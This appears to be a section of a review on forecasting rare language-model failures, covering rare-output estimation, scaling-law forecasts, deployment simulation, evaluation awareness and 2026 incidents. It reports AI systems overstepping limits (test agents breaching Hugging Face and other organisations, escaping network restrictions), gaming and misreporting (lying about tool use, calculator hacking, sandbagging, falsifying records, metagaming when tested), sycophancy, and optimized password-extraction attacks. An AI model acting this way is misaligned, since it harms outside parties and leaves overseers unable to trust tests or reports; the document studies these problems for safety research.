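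Their analysis helps to explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be too high while these were too low. The usual way of assigning a rarity to each test score makes the fitted line rise too fast on average, which pushes forecasts up. But the forecast is too low if the true scores curve upwards away from the line, or if deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. The earlier study used one prompt to generate all the queries for a given substance, so those queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

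Schwarzer and Niekum built a game to show what happens when a test set lacks one kind of query. In the game, a model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are attacks that a search program optimized against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. No method of fitting the scores from the 44 test prompts can correct for this, because ordinary prompts provide little information about how the model responds to optimized ones.

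Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, made the forecast, and adjusted the weights to reduce its error. Another rule discouraged the model from becoming easier to predict by becoming more dangerous. In the password game, this training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of only 3.2. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, for instance if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply. They checked one set of models for such late leaks and found none in 8,064 longer replies.

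### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the more tightly defined problem of estimating the probability that a transformer produces a particular token on a random input. The transformer always outputs its highest-scoring token, and its inputs come from a distribution they specified exactly, such as random strings of English words.

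"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few to see most of these tokens even once.

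Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token and then correct for the search by importance sampling. Two others extrapolate from values inside the model, so they don't need to find such an input. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's activity just before the output for a set of random inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the combinations would produce the token. In this way, 65,536 records yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

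Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising because the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. For example, SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

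The ranking of methods depends on how researchers score them. Wu and Hilton used a loss of r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the search methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

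In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also introduced a method that breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. The method starts with a population of artificial activity patterns, keeps those closest to producing the token, replaces the rest with altered copies of the ones it kept, and repeats. If half survive at each step, 30 steps reach a probability of about 10⁻⁹.

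When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method was best for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition for the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias. Their method draws activity patterns from a fitted distribution, and they traced some severe underestimates to that distribution's tails differing from those of the real activity.

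All these results concern single tokens from very small models, and a developer worried about one token could block it. Dorman and colleagues (2026) have since applied rare-event sampling to whole texts, though their experiments measured the readability of simple stories. Nobody has shown that extrapolation from internal activity works for harmful behaviour in a large model.

### When users differ from the test

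Every method in this section assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in deployment. The 3/n rule and the Gumbel-tail forecast require test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution, and Wu and Hilton's estimates apply only to the distribution they specified. The model must also behave the same way in tests as in deployment, but its behaviour may change if it detects a test.

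Testing can still bound the failure rate in use if the queries there differ from the test distribution by only a limited amount. If no query is more than 100 times as common in use as in the test distribution, the failure rate in use is at most 100 times the rate in testing. Showing that the rate in use is below one in a million then takes 300 million failure-free tests instead of 3 million. Without such a limit, even a small difference can matter a great deal. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst queries, once the deployment is large enough.

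Rewording a question can make a rare failure much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each harmful question, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst paraphrase. Estimates for 30% of the paraphrases predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. However, this was a limited test because the random split put versions of the same questions in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice as large as the first.

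Adversarial users deliberately break the assumption by searching for queries that cause failures and repeating them. Suppose one test query in two million always produces a harmful answer. A test of three million random queries has a 22% chance of missing it, and the average failure rate is below one in a million whether or not the test finds it. If someone finds that query and posts it online, people may use it thousands of times a day. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers and left adaptive attackers to future work.

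Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every input the model could meet a nonzero probability. An adversary could not then choose an input outside the distribution, but might choose one with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The method would have to distinguish 10⁻³⁰ from zero, and researchers have only been able to check probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. Jones and colleagues propose continuing the measurements after release, so that developers can see when the highest elicitation probabilities rise and update the forecast as users' queries change.

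## Forecasts checked against trained and released models

Developers who write down a forecast before they train or release a model can later compare it with what happened. The comparison tests all of the forecast's assumptions together, including that real use will resemble the test. Forecasters have predicted a model's average loss better than its scores on particular tasks. Forecasts of how often a model will misbehave in use are newer, and their results are mixed.

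### The loss of a larger model

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and then use to predict larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five are constants fitted to the small runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

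Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is about 6ND. If α and β are both 0.3, the best use of extra compute is to increase N and D by the same factor. A thousandfold increase in compute then raises each about 32-fold and divides both terms by 2.8. If E is 1.7, a loss of 2.6 falls to about 2.0.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted a scaling law with compute as the only variable to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used this fit to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, without using any results from the GPT-4 run. The forecast was accurate, though OpenAI showed the comparison only as a graph.

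Later forecasters have published their errors. *About Delphi* describes a language model with 25 billion parameters from Marin, a project that develops open models. A forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the model's final loss and used 300 times less compute than the full run. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports forecasts for five models trained after the fit, using up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The largest error was 0.66%.

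These percentages make the forecasts look a little better than they are, because most of the loss is irreducible. If the loss is 2.0 and the irreducible part, E, is 1.7, an error of 0.2% is 0.004, which is 1.3% of the 0.3 that training can change.

Anyone forecasting from a scaling law also assumes that engineers will tune the large model as well as they tuned the small ones. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. They varied how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) they tried at each size. They found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations. With 64 they found a law, but it extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

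Mistakes in small-scale experiments can lead developers to train large models inefficiently. An influential 2020 study concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained several early language models on too little text. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues report that later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that mainly affect small models, such as how to count parameters and tune hyperparameters.

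The choice of formula also affects forecast accuracy. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) uses 221 runs from the 2022 study to predict the losses of larger models in the same study. The average error was 1.34% with a power law and 0.79% with a more flexible curve. Because the outcomes were already public, this backtest is weaker evidence than a forecast registered in advance.

### Scores on particular tasks

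A model with lower loss predicts text better on average, but it may score better, the same or worse on any one task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to describe the trend. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, varied too much to fit, showed no trend, or fell as models improved.

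Performance on the same task can also scale differently in two experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one research group's models but followed a clean trend in another's. The groups used different architectures, question formats and numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to verify a scaling law in their own setting before relying on it.

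Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

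Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predict accuracy from compute, without predicting loss first, using the formula −ln Q = A/Cᵅ. Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, and C is compute. If Q is 50% and α is 0.2, ten times as much compute raises Q to about 65%, and another tenfold increase raises it to about 76%.

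Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on grade-school mathematics.

The two findings are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks, kept the ratio of data to parameters fixed and extrapolated less than tenfold. They also excluded runs that scored within 5 points of guessing from the fit, although a sudden jump in ability usually follows a stretch of such scores. Their result shows that accuracy is often predictable once a model has begun to succeed at a task. It is harder to predict when a model will begin to succeed, which is often what a developer most needs to know about a dangerous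 ability.

Other researchers have given up fixed formulas or added margins of error to their forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network on the public records of many models and uses it to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks. The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) calculates 95% prediction intervals for ten models left out of the fit. Nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores, but they were much wider for some benchmarks than for others.

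### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

A benchmark score measures what a model can do, not how often it will mislead its users. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for forecasting the second of these, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
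2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each listed kind. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before answering. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as inventing a tool's results, falsely claiming to have finished a task, or producing disallowed sexual content. Another model graded the conversations, so all the rates depend on its judgement.

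The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the real test, since those for earlier models were retrospective. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Developers could not have used the revised forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

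Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other used the previous model's rates as the forecast.

### What the simulation predicted correctly

The direction of change matters most for release decisions. Across three launches, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts on 16. When Williams and colleagues added the categories that Challenging Prompts does not cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

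The forecasts were also roughly the right size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The correlation between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91 across 60 combinations of category and launch.

The simulation's predicted rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the published rates for GPT-5.4, but reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives 0.87. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way, so even a forecast of no change produces a high correlation.

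### What it got wrong

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

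The table shows some of the successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled, leaving the forecast 21 times too low. Reusing the old rates never produced an error larger than sixfold. Even with calculator hacking excluded, the simulation would not have scored better overall than reusing the old rates, because the scoring rule gives common behaviours more weight and the forecast for fabricated facts was also poor.

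The simulation did better when rates changed a lot, which is when it was most needed. It was closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

A second registered hypothesis, that the simulation would beat rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, has weak support. The simulation was closer in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues found and corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts method after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmation.

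### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. To separate the two causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Suppose the forecast for some behaviour is 2 in 100,000, this second simulation gives 4, and the rate in real use is 40. The change in users' messages then accounts for a factor of 2 and the artificial conditions for a factor of 10. The two errors can also partly cancel.

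The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the artificial conditions. With perfect conditions, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users. They say they have since fixed this, but they have not yet published a registered forecast made with the corrected software.

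Tools are harder to handle because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past responses and read-only access to networks. When a judge model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

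### What the forecasts leave out

The ChatGPT forecasts exclude temporary chats, employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, outside developers using OpenAI's API, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. They also exclude users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who want to misuse a model may be more common among the excluded users, but the study cannot show whether they are.

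The simulation produces one reply per conversation, so it does not capture how a user and a model influence each other over several turns. Users' habits also change, and rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single model's lifetime than between one model and the next.

The third registered hypothesis was that no unlisted kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, and the audit after release found none. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a behaviour at that rate appears about 20 times on average and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that at most ten unlisted kinds existed and that the audit would notice any that appeared ten times or more. Under those assumptions, the chance of missing one above the threshold is at most 5%.

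The assumption about the audit is the weak point, because an auditor that does not recognise a behaviour as misaligned will miss it however often it appears. The only evidence for the audit's sensitivity is retrospective. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which that behaviour first appeared.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Forecasts of the worst query cover these rarer behaviours, but their errors are large.

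### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

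Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the public data were much less useful for work that involves tools and long tasks. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to such work as for the others. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Hiding this text from the grader increased the average error on misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

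Public data allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking made with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may measure general quality rather than resistance to serious failures, and that their judge was itself an OpenAI model.

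### Whether models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate in tests underestimates its failure rate in use, and more tests of the same kind will not correct this.

Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how graders or overseers will respond. In the table, scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

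| Source | Labelled a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated release | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model could recognise almost every traditional test, often from its format, such as exam-style questions. The SWE-Bench row shows that recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Some real users' conversations also look like tests, because people try out a model's abilities or ask for help with schoolwork.

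Simulated conversations looked much like real ones, which supports the method. But the comparison used GPT-5.2 to replay its own ChatGPT conversations, so only the last reply was new. A more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed, and might not mention them.

A model's awareness of being tested can increase without anyone intending it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 during a stage of training meant to improve its abilities. Although that stage included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Earlier work had found that such reasoning changed how often o3 misbehaved.

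Later safety training had uneven effects. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the end of that stage and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

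Metagaming also occurs in real use, though rarely. Manual checks confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These rates come from different models and count only reasoning that the models wrote down.

### Releases and tests that surprised developers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its May 2025 account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that results from its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy. In the case of emergent misalignment,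 too, developers had not measured the property that changed.

In 2026 several models caused harm during testing, before their developers had released them. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

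Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In September an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run, despite restrictions on its network access, and OpenAI stopped the run.

A forecast of the failure rate among users would have been irrelevant in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, because the people harmed were not users. The developers had relied on the claim that a model under test could not affect anything outside the test. Bounds on a model that can act on other computers therefore need to cover the testing period as well as public release.

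### Release decisions and safety cases

OpenAI reports that it has used deployment simulation to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform decisions about releases. It does not describe delaying or stopping any release because of a simulated rate alone. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that an error as large as the one for calculator hacking limits how much anyone can rely on the current method.

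The incidents had more visible consequences. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models. After the September incident, it said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

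Stopping a release requires less precise evidence than approving one. A few clear violations in testing show that a model can exceed its authority, even if the exact rate is unknown. To approve the release, a developer would have to show that violations are rare enough in use, which requires the assumptions about users, tools and evaluation awareness described above. If the model is shelved, nobody will observe its behaviour in public use, so researchers cannot check whether the tests overstated the danger.

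In September 2026 OpenAI proposed using safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers already write them in fields such as nuclear power and railways. The format lets a reviewer challenge each step separately. For example, a developer might argue that a coding agent is safe to use inside the company because it rarely exceeds its authority, because monitoring catches most violations, and because the agent cannot reach outside systems.

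A forecast from simulated sessions could support the first of these claims if the developer later compares it with real sessions. The other two claims are about the monitoring and the network, so they need separate tests. A safety case for the July cybersecurity test would have depended on the claim that the agents were isolated, and a low forecast rate of misbehaviour would not have made that claim true.
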